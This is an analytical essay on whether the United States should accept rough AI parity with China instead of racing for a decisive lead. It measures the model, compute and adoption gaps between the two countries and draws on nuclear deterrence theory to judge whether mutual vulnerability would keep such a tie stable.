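# Accepting rough AI parity with China instead of pursuing a decisive lead

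## The choice between a decisive lead and rough parity

Rough parity in artificial intelligence (AI) means that neither the United States nor China has a large enough lead in AI to coerce or disarm the other. Some analysts argue that the United States would be safer accepting rough parity than racing for a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. They borrow from Cold War nuclear strategy. Washington and Moscow could each absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker, so neither could disarm the other or gain by striking first. American AI policy leans toward racing. Politicians of both parties talk about a race with China that the country must not lose. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) traces this consensus through government, Congress and civil society.

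Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans at most or all cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all of it. Governments have reason to care about both because machines that do skilled work would make an economy richer and an army better equipped. Some people also expect the first builder of superintelligence to dominate everyone else. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) reconstructs their argument from their writings. On this view, once AI systems do most of the research that improves AI, the speed of human experts no longer limits progress, and a small gap between two countries could widen quickly. The leader could then use its systems to develop weapons, such as missile defences that blunt a nuclear strike, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, and huge swarms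 of autonomous drones. It could end up able to neutralise its rivals cheaply and at little risk to itself.

A first-mover advantage is the benefit of reaching a capability before a rival, whether or not that benefit lasts. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, as Graylin points out in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, and gave Washington no permanent control over the Soviet Union. Lock-in happens when a temporary lead becomes one that rivals can no longer contest. People who want a decisive lead in AI tend to think lock-in is likely enough that the United States should make sure no rival achieves it.

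### The case for a decisive lead

Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis in early 2025, said that two 2024 essays did the most to spread the strategy. They were *Situational Awareness*, by former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, and *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei went further than most in describing what a country should do with a lead.

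Amodei writes about "powerful AI", which he describes as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He sees no strong reason to believe that it will inherently favour democracy or peace, and he worries that it will improve the propaganda and surveillance that autocrats rely on. He therefore wants democracies to be ahead when it arrives, and proposes an "entente strategy", a term from a then forthcoming paper at RAND, an American research organisation. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, scale up its AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. This should give it a clear advantage, "even just a temporary one". The coalition would use that advantage to build military superiority (the stick) and would share the benefits of AI with countries that support it (the carrot). As more countries joined, the holdouts would become isolated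 and eventually be better off giving up the competition and accepting the same bargain. Amodei hopes that democracies could then turn their superiority into a durable advantage and an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

This plan for winning without a war depends heavily on what China does in the meantime. For some period, China would see the threat coming but would not yet have accepted the offer. Aschenbrenner recognizes this problem and, in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, suggests offering China a deal once an American victory is clear, partly to avoid last-ditch military attempts at sabotage.

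In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that came close to the American frontier at lower cost, and Amodei restated his position in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to need millions of chips. American companies would have those chips, and if China got them too, the world would be bipolar, with powerful AI in both countries. Otherwise it would be unipolar, at least for a while, and the United States and its allies might make a temporary lead durable, because AI systems can help build smarter ones. He thought that only well-enforced export controls could keep the chips out of China. He said the controls were meant to prevent authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance, not to deny them AI's benefits in science and medicine.

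Amodei's remarks on a bipolar world are the most direct challenge to accepting parity. He wrote that even if the two countries had equally good AI systems, China could probably direct more talent, capital and attention to military uses. He argued that this, together with China's large industrial base, could give it a commanding lead in everything.

Amodei gives this argument only a few sentences and no figures. Some of the best support for it comes from Graylin, a technology executive who spent decades working with China and who opposes the race. Graylin writes that an AI model can need more than 12 months to get the American military's security accreditation, and he cites reports that planners of the 2026 operations against Iran used a model that was 20 months old. He says Chinese agencies face far fewer delays. He concludes that Washington should worry less about having the newest model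 and more about putting models to use. But someone who shares Amodei's fears could conclude from the same facts that if China turns models into military power faster, the United States needs a lead in models just to keep up militarily.

The claim about a durable advantage looks weaker, partly because of what Amodei himself had written three months earlier. A footnote in *Machines of Loving Grace* grants that powerful AI will probably help to create more powerful AI, and then predicts that the effect will be smaller than readers might imagine, because hardware, experiments and other things besides intelligence limit progress. In the DeepSeek essay the same feedback is what might make a lead last. There is no outright contradiction, since he calls a lasting lead only a possibility. Still, it's a thin basis for a strategy whose payoff is an eternal 1991. (His essays of 2026 turn to the pace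 of development.)

The American government made AI dominance an official goal in July 2025. In his foreword to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), President Trump described "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" as a national security imperative. The plan compares the contest to the space race. Its three pillars are faster innovation, more data centres and power for them, and a foreign policy that exports American AI to allies while denying advanced computing to adversaries. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, warned that a country which falls behind China on AI will fall behind everywhere. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes his remark as a rare case of agreement between the parties.

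"Dominance" in the plan may not mean what Amodei or Aschenbrenner meant. The plan predicts that the country with "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits, which sounds more like market share than a sudden leap to superintelligence. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a shift between administrations. Senior officials under President Biden came to fear that whoever reached AGI first would hold an irreversible lead. Several of Trump's advisers rejected the idea that AGI was close, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. Even that milder aim has problems. Commenting in *Noteworthy* (2025), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Vivek Chilukuri saw a tension between calling publicly for dominance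 and asking allies to depend on American systems.

Rough parity is compatible with a good deal of commercial success. The United States could sell most of the world's chips and models and still be unable to coerce or disarm China. Advocates of parity oppose seeking a lead that would let the United States coerce or disarm it.

Supporters of racing often argue that China will race whatever the United States does, so parity isn't really an option. The public evidence for this is not strong. Transformer finds no mention of AGI or superintelligence in China's AI+ Initiative, its main AI strategy, and only a cautious line about exploring paths to general AI in the Five-Year Plan of March 2026. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reaches a similar view of China's public conduct, but warns that Beijing may feel compelled to race if the American story about a race takes hold.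 However, *Mutually Assured Deregulation* records that Xi Jinping ordered his country in October 2018 to "occup[y] the high ground" in core AI technologies. Beijing's internal deliberations are also opaque, so scholars have to infer its intentions from public messages, which would look much the same whether it had no interest in superintelligence or was hiding its interest.

### The parity claim

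Stated as an argument, the case for accepting rough parity has four premises:

1. Neither the United States nor China can be sure of winning a race for a decisive strategic advantage.
2. The prospect of one side winning is itself dangerous.
3. A near-tie leaves each side unable to coerce the other.
4. Such a tie can last.

If all four hold, the United States is better off aiming for rough parity and maintaining it than risking a war by pursuing a decisive lead.

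To maintain parity, the United States would have to keep building AI, because if it stopped alone, China would soon pull ahead. Parity doesn't require a joint pause either. Two countries can be level while both move fast, and a pause that began when one was far ahead would freeze the gap. Pausing for safety therefore needs a separate argument. Nor can a supporter of parity consistently be indifferent to the United States falling behind, since a decisive Chinese lead would end parity just as an American one would. When Vice President Vance warned that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", he was answering people who want to stop AI development, and a supporter of parity could agree with him.

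This mix of building and self-limitation has a precedent. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) addresses the objection that restraint would be an undue concession to a rival, and notes that the United States deliberately structured its nuclear forces for strategic stability rather than to be able to win a nuclear war against the Soviet Union. The United States kept building weapons during this time, so the case is a closer model for parity than for a pause.

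Doubt about winning the race is the easiest premise to defend. Even people who favour the race rarely promise victory, and Amadori and colleagues find that these supporters treat China as a serious contender. The law professors Arbel and Tokson add that knowledge about AI leaks. OpenAI said little about its methods when it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, but the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. Mateusz argues that even a much stronger country can fail to get its way, as the United States did in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. That comparison is less helpful than it looks, because American forces overthrew the Iraqi government within weeks and then failed to build the Iraq they wanted, and a country that only wanted to disarm its rival could skip the second task. How much doubt is reasonable depends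 mainly on how close the two countries are and which kind of closeness matters.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a state close to winning the race may be attacked by its rival. It starts from assumptions that supporters of racing share: superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and governments understand this. A government that believes it is behind therefore has a reason to attack before the leader finishes, and a stronger case for racing also implies a more dangerous race. This seems right as far as it goes, and Aschenbrenner, who supports racing, partly concedes it when he worries about sabotage. But states don't always act on such a reason, and the United States did not go to war to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. The argument therefore needs evidence about preventive war, in which a state attacks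 now because it expects to be weaker later. Katzke and Futerman propose mutual restraint, which goes further than accepting parity.

Rough parity means that neither side can coerce or disarm the other, and Amodei's point about military uses is a reason to doubt that similar AI systems would produce that condition. The nuclear analogy gives another. Each superpower relied for protection on a force that could survive an attack and retaliate, and it could have had such a force with far fewer weapons than its rival. An equally good AI model is not obviously a means of retaliation. Rough parity in AI would still require one, which could turn out to be the old nuclear arsenals. Even then, the result might not be peaceful. Mateusz describes a standoff in which neither side dares to strike first but both fight proxy wars that could escalate.

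The two camps disagree most about whether a tie can last. Arbel and Tokson expect leads to be temporary because diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity will slow self-improving AI. They also cite Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who argue that AI does not lend itself to natural monopoly. But they admit that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades. On the other side, Amadori and colleagues quote a fundraising document in which Anthropic predicted that companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. A pitch to investors is poor evidence, but the prediction is based on a feedback loop that also worries more careful writers, in which AI speeds up AI research.

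Few of these critics of the race would accept all four premises. Arbel and Tokson still want American leadership, but based on safety and usefulness as well as raw capability. Graylin wants to keep competing, mostly over who puts AI to use most widely. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, rejects the entente strategy as contrary to American security interests, but this argument against racing does not by itself support parity.

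The case for parity also contains a tension. A race frightens the country that is behind because a decisive advantage might be within reach, but parity lasts only if that advantage is out of reach or each side can stop the other from gaining it. A supporter of parity can try to reconcile these claims by saying that the chance of a decisive win is large enough to alarm a nuclear power but too small to be worth pursuing. That might work if AI improves gradually and rivals catch up. It gets much harder if capability can jump suddenly or the first country to arrive can lock in its lead, because even a small chance of winning is then a chance of winning everything, and each government has to wonder whether the other has decided to pursue it.

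## What counts as rough parity, and how close the two countries are

Two countries are in rough parity if neither could use AI to coerce or disarm the other. News reports usually use "parity" more narrowly, to mean that the best Chinese model scores about as well as the best American one. Equal scores are neither necessary nor sufficient for rough parity.

Several things besides the quality of its best model affect whether a country could use AI to dominate another. Computing power limits how large a model its companies can train and how many copies they can run at once. Adoption across the economy determines how much a model adds to economic output, and military use determines how much it adds to military power. Companies also have unreleased models, which may be better than any the public can test. Public measurements are decent for released models, rough for computing power, and poor for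 adoption, military use and unreleased models.

### Lag and level

Analysts measure the gap between models in two ways. The lag is how long ago the leading country first had a model as good as the follower's best one today. The level gap is how much better the leader's best model is now than the follower's.

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI finds that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. At that pace, a lag of seven months is 14 × 7/12, or about 8 points. If progress triples to 42 points a year and the follower stays seven months behind, the gap grows to about 25 points, which would take 21 months to gain at the old pace.

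To stay seven months behind, the follower has to speed up as much as the leader does. If the leader triples its pace while the follower continues at 14 points a year, the level gap grows from 8 points to 36 after a year. The lag grows only from seven months to about ten, so tracking the lag alone would miss most of the change.

Converting between months and points is imprecise because models arrive in jumps. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, and by 8 points, since January 2026. At 14 points a year, a four-month gap would be less than 5 points. Epoch compares the 8-point gap to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but nobody has shown how many points make a military difference.

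### The best models

Epoch AI's scores up to December 2025 show that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The average is more reliable than any one model's score. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, for example, scored 145.3 with a margin of error from 139.8 to 153.2, a range equal to nearly a year of progress at the recent pace.

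The American government does its own testing through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In April 2026, CAISI judged the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai had released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of six months. On cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months.

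CAISI uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates one ability score for each model from its results on many tests. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, so a model that solved half of a set of tasks would solve about 91 percent after gaining 400 points. The individual tests show how much depends on which ones go into the score:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
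|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Fixing real software problems (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Building cyberattacks (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

All three models score near the maximum on the mathematics and science tests, so these tests barely distinguish between them. PortBench is harder, and CAISI keeps it private so developers can't train on its tasks. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding tests, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test CAISI built.

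The cyber results show that a short lag can coincide with a wide gap in performance. GLM-5.2 was only four months behind, yet it scored well under half as much as Anthropic's Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. American models had evidently improved a great deal in a short time.

CAISI's estimates have weak points. Scores depend on how testers run a model, and GLM-5.2's mathematics results were 5 to 10 percent lower without a special prompt that Z.ai supplied. Measuring the lag when a Chinese model is released also makes China look closer than it usually is, because the lag grows every day until a better Chinese model comes out.

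The boldest claims that China had caught up came after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted by the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, thought Kimi K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom that China lagged by six to eight months. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks. Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). These results put the models close together, although Moonshot chose which results to publish.

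Kimi K3 came close to a tie in ordinary coding, but British and American government testers found a much larger gap in cyber ability, a skill that armed forces and spies would want. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed the model significantly below the newest frontier systems. Forkast (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, against an average of 76.2 percent for American frontier models.

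Percentages are the least informative way to state the gap. In April, Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reported a 2.7 percent gap from Stanford's AI Index. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gave Bloomberg Intelligence's June figure of 6 percent, and in October *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent. Taken together, these figures would mean the gap doubled and then halved within six months, yet Bloomberg's own figures show it falling from 9 percent in May to 6 percent in June. Different tests produce different percentages, and scores capped at 100 bunch together as the tests become easy for the models.

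Estimates in months agree more closely. NDTV reports that a study by Britain's AI Security Institute found leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. DeepSeek's own researchers estimated their lag in October at roughly three to six months, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). A reasonable estimate of the American lead in released models for 2026 as a whole is four to eight months.

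The American lead may be about to grow. In late November, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.ai had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship, GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at stopping rivals from training on their models' answers. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost access to computing power abroad, which an American rule has restricted since 19 November. The report relies on anonymous sources, and a late release is only indirect evidence of a wider gap. Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, the same week, and says it performs like models about three or four times its size.

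### Computing power

The gap in compute is much wider. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch bases these figures on customs records and production data, so they count computing power by location. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* counts by owner instead, and puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* measures Epoch's ownership data in gigawatts of electricity and gets about 11 percent, which probably overstates China's share of computing power because its chips do less computing per watt. Epoch AI's May 2025 count of computing clusters put China's share at 15 percent.

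It's hard to tell from these shares how much compute Chinese developers can use. When a Chinese company rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia, a count by location credits them to Malaysia. Smuggled chips are also hard to count. Epoch's median estimate is that the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips were smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of China's total compute, but the plausible range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat data on Chinese clusters as lower bounds because so little is public. Still, if China's true share were 20 percent, the United States would have more than three times as much compute.

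Chinese factories won't close the gap soon either. Epoch expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips.

Chinese companies have kept their models close to American ones with much less compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, and that companies with less compute can try to make up for it by using theirs more efficiently. Copying from American models also helps. But a country that trains a good model with little compute still needs chips to run it. If both countries had equally good and efficient models, the one with seven times the compute could run about seven times as many copies. A person choosing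 a chatbot wouldn't notice the difference, but a government that wanted a million AI systems to search for software flaws or do research would.

### Adoption, military use and unreleased models

Epoch finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Revenue is a poor guide to adoption, though, because Chinese companies charge less and give many of their models away. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that China is most likely to dominate in applications. China already outdoes the United States in most forms of advanced manufacturing, and its government can more easily override concerns about lost jobs or intellectual property. These are good reasons to expect faster adoption in China, but they aren't measurements of it.

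There is hardly any public measurement of how close the two countries are in military use of AI. Graylin's figure for American delays suggests that a lag in models might matter little. If security accreditation takes 12 months, American forces get a model a year after its release. An equally good Chinese model comes out about seven months after the American one, so if the Chinese military took five months to put it to use, both sides would start using equally capable models at about the same time. If it took less than five months, the Chinese military would be ahead despite China's weaker AI industry. The actual Chinese delay isn't public.

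Unreleased models could change all these comparisons. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with publicly released models, leaving out any that companies keep for their own use. The true gap is larger than the public one if American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do, and smaller if the reverse is true. This matters most to people who expect AI to speed up AI research, because a company can use an unreleased model to build its successor.

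### Kahl's uneven two-power order

Colin Kahl, who was under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration, expects this unevenness to last. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (*Foreign Affairs*, January 2026), he argues that the competition is splitting into separate domains: frontier models, computing infrastructure, influence over the technologies and standards the world uses, and the integration of AI into physical systems such as robots, factories and weapons. An edge in one domain doesn't automatically carry over to another. American firms might keep their lead in advanced AI services, while Chinese companies spread slightly weaker but cheaper technology around the world and build AI into machines and infrastructure. Kahl calls the outcome "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity".

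He thought this outcome more likely because President Trump had decided in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, then the company's second most powerful chip. The November rule on overseas computing makes it less likely. The rest of his assessment has held up well. He put American firms' share of global compute at about 70 percent and Chinese firms' at about 10 percent, close to Epoch's October figures by location, and Kimi K3 fits his observation that Chinese models were catching up.

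Two countries that lead in different fields may still not be in rough parity. Their strengths can't simply be averaged, because the ability to disarm the other country is enough to end rough parity. If the United States could use cyberattacks to disable China's nuclear command system, better Chinese robots wouldn't make up for it. Strengths offset each other only when each country can use its own to resist or punish what the other might do. If China could build drones faster than American forces could destroy them, that might offset an American strength, but a lead in factory automation that had no effect on a war wouldn't, at least in the short run.

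Some strengths also turn into others more quickly. A country with spare compute can use it for AI research, which could soon yield better models and then better weapons and robots. Using excellent factories to build chip plants and power stations takes years. Kahl's uneven order therefore seems more likely to last if AI progress is gradual than if research speeds up sharply.

### How large a gap is too large

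A lead is decisive only if the leader can use it to gain a decisive advantage before the rival catches up or finds a defence, so no fixed number of months or points marks the end of rough parity. If a better model helps to design a missile defence that takes five years to build, a rival seven months behind in models has plenty of time to respond. But seven months would be ample for a cyberattack, which might need only weeks of preparation. The size of the capability gap matters too, because a model 25 points ahead may be able to do things that one 8 points ahead can't.

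By this standard, rough parity probably holds at the end of 2026. American models are some months ahead of China's, and the US has several times as much compute, but none of these measurements suggests that either country could use AI to disarm the other. Doubling the lag wouldn't obviously change that. Cyber is the most likely exception, because the capability gap there is wide and an attacker doesn't need to build anything large.

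### Parity by accident and parity by policy

The US government wants a larger lead and Chinese companies want to catch up, but so far neither side has succeeded enough to dominate. Nobody chose the resulting parity, and a change in chip supply or the pace of research could end it without either government deciding to.

A government with a parity policy would try to narrow the gap if it grew too wide in either direction, so the United States would choose not to extend its lead past some point. The November rule fits such a policy only if Washington believes China would otherwise pull ahead, and the compute figures give little reason to think so. Kahl wants the United States to adapt to a long competition without a clear winner and to work with China on shared risks, but he does not go so far as to recommend parity as a goal.

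Anyone who wanted to maintain parity would need to know both today's lag and how it would change if American companies slowed down, which is the question tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*. They distinguish the capabilities that China gets from its own compute, talent and data from those that it gets from the United States, for instance by smuggling chips or copying models. An American slowdown would leave less to copy, while China's own efforts could continue. DeepSeek's researchers expected their lag to grow to nine months if they could no longer train on American models' answers, so by their estimate this training shortens their lag by three to six months. If they are right, China might take longer to overtake a slower America than the present lag suggests.

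A policy of parity also has to allow for error in measuring the gap. During 2026, published estimates of China's lag ranged from a couple of weeks to about eight months, and they were based mostly on released models. A government that tried to hold the gap at zero would spend much of its effort reacting to noise in the estimates. It could more realistically try to keep the gap within a range that is wide enough to allow for this error but narrow enough that neither country would have a decisive lead at either end.

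## How mutual vulnerability worked between nuclear rivals

A government that managed to keep the AI gap narrow still wouldn't know whether the result was stable. Between nuclear rivals, stability depended less on how many weapons each side had than on whether those weapons could survive an attack. A country has a second-strike capability if enough of its forces would survive an attack to inflict unacceptable damage in return. When two rivals both have this capability, they are mutually vulnerable, meaning that each can do the other unacceptable harm and neither can remove that threat.

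Mutual vulnerability means that each country's cities and people are exposed to attack, but its weapons have to be safe. Waltz (1981) argues in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* that if each of two countries could destroy most of the other's forces in one surprise attack, both would be tempted to strike, if only for fear that the other would strike first.

Crisis stability means that neither side has an incentive to strike first in a crisis. That incentive depends on how likely an attack seems and how much a first strike would reduce the damage. Suppose a government thinks its rival will attack with probability p. It would suffer damage A if it waited and was attacked, or damage B from the rival's surviving weapons if it struck first. Counting only the damage, striking first looks better when p is greater than B/A. If a first strike would cut the damage to a tenth, a probability just over 10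 percent is enough to justify it. If retaliation would be as bad as the attack itself, even a government certain of being attacked gains nothing by going first. The rival can make the same calculation, so when forces are vulnerable, each side's fear of attack gives the other more reason to fear one.

Arms-race stability means that neither country has an incentive to build more weapons to gain an advantage or to prevent its rival from gaining one. If a country could not disarm its rival no matter how many missiles it added, it has little reason to add them, and its rival has little reason to respond if it does.

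### Equal numbers, different incentives

If two countries have 100 single-warhead missiles each, and a warhead destroys the missile it is aimed at 80 percent of the time, an attacker has to fire all 100 to destroy 80. The attacker then has none left, while its rival has 20, so attacking has made it the weaker side.

Now put ten warheads on every missile. The countries are still exactly equal, but ten missiles are enough to aim one warhead at each of the victim's 100. The attacker could also aim two or three warheads at each target:

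| Warheads per missile | Warheads aimed at each target | Missiles the attacker fires | Missiles the attacker keeps | Missiles the victim has left, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 90 | 20 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 3 | 30 | 70 | 0.8 |

The last two rows assume that each warhead succeeds or fails independently, but a fault in the attacker's targeting could make many miss together. Still, the change gives each country a strong reason to fire first in a crisis, even though neither has gained on the other. It also harms arms-race stability, because a new missile with ten warheads threatens eight enemy missiles on average, while a new missile with one warhead threatens less than one.

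Very unequal forces can also be stable. Suppose one country has 1,000 missiles and its rival has 20 missiles with ten warheads each. Ten of the rival's missiles are on submarines that the first country can't find. If the first country attacks, it has to expect up to 100 warheads in return. Building another 1,000 missiles wouldn't change that, but a way to find the submarines would.

### The theory of the nuclear revolution

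The political scientist Robert Jervis built a general theory on this logic in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), which Nina Tannenwald explains in her essay for Gavin's *Book Review Roundtable*. Before nuclear weapons, a country protected its people by defeating the enemy's army. Once both sides have a second-strike capability, even the loser of a war can destroy the winner's society, so military victory no longer provides that protection. A country with a secure force is safe from deliberate attack even if its rival's arsenal is much larger. Jervis concluded that if the theory is right about the influence of nuclear weapons, the superpowers will be at peace, crises will be rare, and neither the nuclear nor the conventional balance will have much effect on the outcome of political disputes.

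Waltz gives two reasons why extra weapons add so little. First, when the question is whether their country would lose two cities or ten, leaders stop calculating the odds and look for a way out, so large errors in estimating the damage don't matter. Second, in a point Waltz takes from the strategist Bernard Brodie, missiles don't fight each other, so a better American missile doesn't make a Soviet one useless. The British battleship *Dreadnought* made older battleships obsolete in 1906 because battleships do fight each other. Waltz adds that missiles still have to survive an attack by other missiles, but he considers that a much simpler problem.

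Charles Glaser, another political scientist, refines the argument about damage in his contribution to *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 25* (Goldgeier, Glaser and colleagues, 2019). The difference in damage between no warheads and one is enormous, and so is the difference between one and ten. But once tens of warheads have hit major cities and transport hubs, and certainly once hundreds have, energy, communications and trade may collapse together, and a still larger attack would add little damage. It is hard to doubt that such a point exists, but Glaser knows of no comprehensive public study of such a collapse, so nobody can say how many warheads it would take to reach it.

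If this is right, mutual vulnerability, not numerical parity, kept the superpowers from attacking each other, and it could have done so even with very unequal arsenals.

### How secure the forces were

The theory assumes that a secure retaliatory force is easy to get and keep. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, had attacked that assumption three decades before Jervis's book. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, complained that Americans had reacted to the Soviet satellite Sputnik by trying to match Soviet bombers and missiles, when deterrence required an ability to strike back after an attack. He listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force. It must

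1. operate safely and affordably in peacetime,
2. survive the enemy's attack,
3. receive a decision to retaliate,
4. reach enemy territory,
5. get through the enemy's defences, and
6. destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation.

A bomber's chances of clearing each hurdle multiply. If it had an 80 percent chance at each of the last five, it would complete its mission only about a third of the time (0.8 to the fifth power).

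Wohlstetter disputed a claim by the journalist Richard Rovere that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter a Soviet Union with 10,000 missiles. He calculated that even a well-sheltered bomber would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack directed at it. The United States could not count on planes already in the air either. The average bomber flew 31 hours a month, or about 4 percent of the time, although many people believed that a third of the bomber force was always airborne and ready.

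Wohlstetter's fears about the early 1960s proved excessive, since the Soviet Union built intercontinental missiles more slowly than he and many others expected. The United States also did much of what he wanted, including putting missiles on submarines. He and Jervis disagree less than it seems, since both think a secure second-strike capability deters attack. Wohlstetter stresses that a country has to keep working to have one.

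Later historical work fits the theory less well, because it suggests that the United States never stopped trying to make Soviet forces vulnerable. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* lists several recent studies that find states constantly trying to make their rivals' weapons less survivable. One of them, Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green's "Stalking the Secure Second Strike" (2015), uses declassified documents and interviews to argue that American intelligence was much better than scholars had assumed at tracking Soviet missile submarines and, later, mobile missiles on land, both of which were supposed to be impossible to find.

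It is debatable how much this proves, because finding some of a rival's submarines is very different from destroying all of them, along with hundreds of missiles on land, before any can fire. No American president risked trying. But the research undermines the idea that once a country acquires a second-strike capability, it has it for good. It also suggests that a country might not know when it has lost that capability, because a rival that finds its submarines has good reason to keep quiet.

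The behaviour of political leaders also fits the theory badly. Tannenwald points out that if they had believed it, they would have kept small arsenals and skipped missile defence. Instead, the superpowers built tens of thousands of warheads. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2023), write that both saw benefits in nuclear primacy and neither "was willing to risk falling behind". Jervis answered that leaders kept thinking about nuclear weapons as if they were ordinary ones. He also saw that such thinking could sustain itself, since American planners might see no military use in superiority and still want it because they thought the Russians believed in it.

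That answer may save the theory as advice about what states should do, but it makes the theory less reliable as a prediction of what they will do. The superpowers had a good deal of crisis stability, meaning that neither had much reason to strike first in a crisis, but they had very little arms-race stability, and both kept building new weapons. This is a reason to doubt that accepting parity in AI would calm the competition.

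### Whether superiority wins crises

Leaders who wanted more weapons may also have been right that superiority is useful, even when both sides can retaliate. In a nuclear crisis, each side runs some risk of war in the hope that the other will give way. Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown University, argues that a state with nuclear superiority can expect to suffer less in a war and so can run a greater risk (Kroenig 2013). If war would be 100 times as bad as giving way, a state should accept a risk of up to 1 percent before it concedes. If its larger arsenal makes war only 50 times as bad, it can accept up to 2 percent and outlast its rival.

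The reasoning is sound if the costs of war differ greatly between the two sides. Glaser thinks they don't under mutual assured destruction, when each side can destroy the other as a functioning society. If war would be 100 times as bad for one side and 99 times as bad for the other, the tolerable risks are 1 percent and 1.01 percent, and the side that cares more about the dispute will probably win. Kroenig compares a crisis to a game of chicken in which the smaller car swerves first. T. Negeen Pegahi of the US Naval War College replies in the same roundtable that a smaller repair bill matters little to a driver who would die in the crash.

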